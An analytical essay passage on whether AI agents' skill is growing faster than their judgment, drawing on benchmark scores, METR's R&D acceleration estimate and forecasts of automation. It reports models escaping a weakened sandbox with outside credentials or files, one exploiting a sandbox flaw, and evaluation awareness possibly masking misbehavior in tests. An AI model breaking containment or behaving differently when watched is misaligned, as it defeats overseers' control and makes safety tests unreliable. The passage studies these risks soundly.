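The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

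This is evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tasks a program can grade. A freelance brief leaves out a lot, and the agent has to work out what the client would want. But the client still chooses the goal, and the evaluators review the finished work, so an agent could score well on the index without noticing that a client's plan is bad.

The same table makes it possible to compare two successive versions of Fable on several kinds of work.

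| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work, graded with a rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% |

The freelance score more than doubled, a larger rise than in either coding benchmark, while the rubric-graded score rose by less than 5 points. If only ease of checking mattered, both scores should have lagged behind the coding benchmarks. One release is weak evidence of a trend, but the gains in this one don't divide simply between checkable work and the rest.

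A test with expert teams fits the idea of a widening gap better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work through demanding scientific scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But the account describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" like those of earlier models. Mythos 5.2 cited research only superficially relevant to the work and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

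The amount of work the model could take on therefore nearly doubled between the two versions, but a familiar weakness remained. Anthropic's account gives no count of either version's failures, so they may have become rarer.

### Faster research and Patel's change of mind

Faster AI research could widen the gap or help researchers close it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

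The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Lorica points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work.

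METR has estimated that a in the simple model above has doubled, but it has no estimate for b. If a was 10 and b was 5, the gap was growing by 2 points a round (10 × 0.7 − 5). If a doubles to 20 and nothing else changes, the gap grows by 9 points a round (20 × 0.7 − 5). If a developer speeds up skill training without also speeding up direct training in judgment, a small gap can quickly become a large one.

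In June, Patel stressed the limits of training on checkable tasks. In November, he changed his mind about the pace of progress. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

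Patel accepts Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. But he draws the opposite lesson from it, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models more capable, and they can find out by trying it. Patel therefore thinks persistence on well-defined problems will achieve even more in AI research than it has in mathematics.

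This argument holds even if models lack good judgment today. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, though he adds that it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. This matches the first row of the table at the start of this section, in which models improve broadly but skill is ahead of judgment.

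Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that someone first has to define what the research should improve. She argues that most of the work is turning vague concepts into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also notes that researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that these models have since proved useful in many other fields.

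His measures do seem hard to exploit, and better learning could improve judgment a lot. In the model, AI research could raise t and b as well as a. But testing how well an agent predicts text or masters a game doesn't show whether it will consider the database before raising the retry limit. Researchers who select new training methods only by such measures could miss whether a method improves or harms foresight.

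Patel's timetable is also disputed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, but this doesn't settle how evenly skill and judgment will improve. A slower pace would at least give developers more time to observe delayed consequences.

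### Staying within known limits

Agents' conduct is another kind of evidence, and the recent trend is encouraging. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

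This improvement did not come from a loss of skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the model that mostly stayed in the sandbox is also the one that did so well on freelance projects. It also became better at hacking. In a test on 1,829 published security flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

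Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's behavioral audits in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

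As a rough calculation, suppose the model recognized the sandbox test in 43% of scenarios and always behaved well in those. All of its violations would then fall in the other 57%, where the rate would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%, still far below 39%. But if the model recognized the test in 90% of scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could be due to the model recognizing the test.

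Rare violations can be serious when a model is very capable. If a model breaks its limits a tenth as often as its predecessor but does twenty times the damage each time, it does twice as much harm in total. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but warned that the misaligned actions it occasionally takes can be very concerning because of its abilities. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

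Violations also happen outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it also found misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and this misbehavior was aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at an independent goal. That is consistent with an agent that pursues the goal it was given with too little regard for anything else.

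Obeying a known limit is one of the easier parts of judgment to train, because a program can detect a violation immediately. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that b can be large when developers have such a check and use it.

### Foreseeing a new harm

The fifty retries break no rule of this kind, so a model could get a perfect score of 0% on the sandbox test and still fail to take the database into account.

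Anthropic has published one result on this kind of foresight. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users. The highly skilled engineers who wrote that code had missed these bugs, so the model showed more foresight than they did on those changes.

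It would also have missed the other two-thirds, and a catch rate means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident, and the reviewer flags a third of those changes along with 2% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 changes, it would flag about 33 dangerous changes and 2,000 harmless ones, or about 60 false alarms for every real one. Engineers who get that many warnings may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's report doesn't give its reviewer's false alarm rate.

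The volume of code also matters. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude was writing it. If each line were as risky as before, there would be eight times as many incidents, and a reviewer that stopped a third of them would still leave more than five times the original number. Anthropic considers Claude's code roughly as good as its engineers' now and expects it to improve, which would lower the risk per line. But even with the reviewer, each line would have to be about a fifth as risky to keep the number of incidents from rising. Human reviewers can't easily make up the difference, because they are already a bottleneck at the company.

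Anthropic has published this result for only one point in time, so the result can't show whether foresight is improving faster or slower than skill. The company could find out by repeating the analysis with each new model, using incidents from after that model's training data ended and mixing in changes that caused no trouble. It could then measure the share of dangerous changes each model catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, and compare this measure of foresight with the speed-up in training code.
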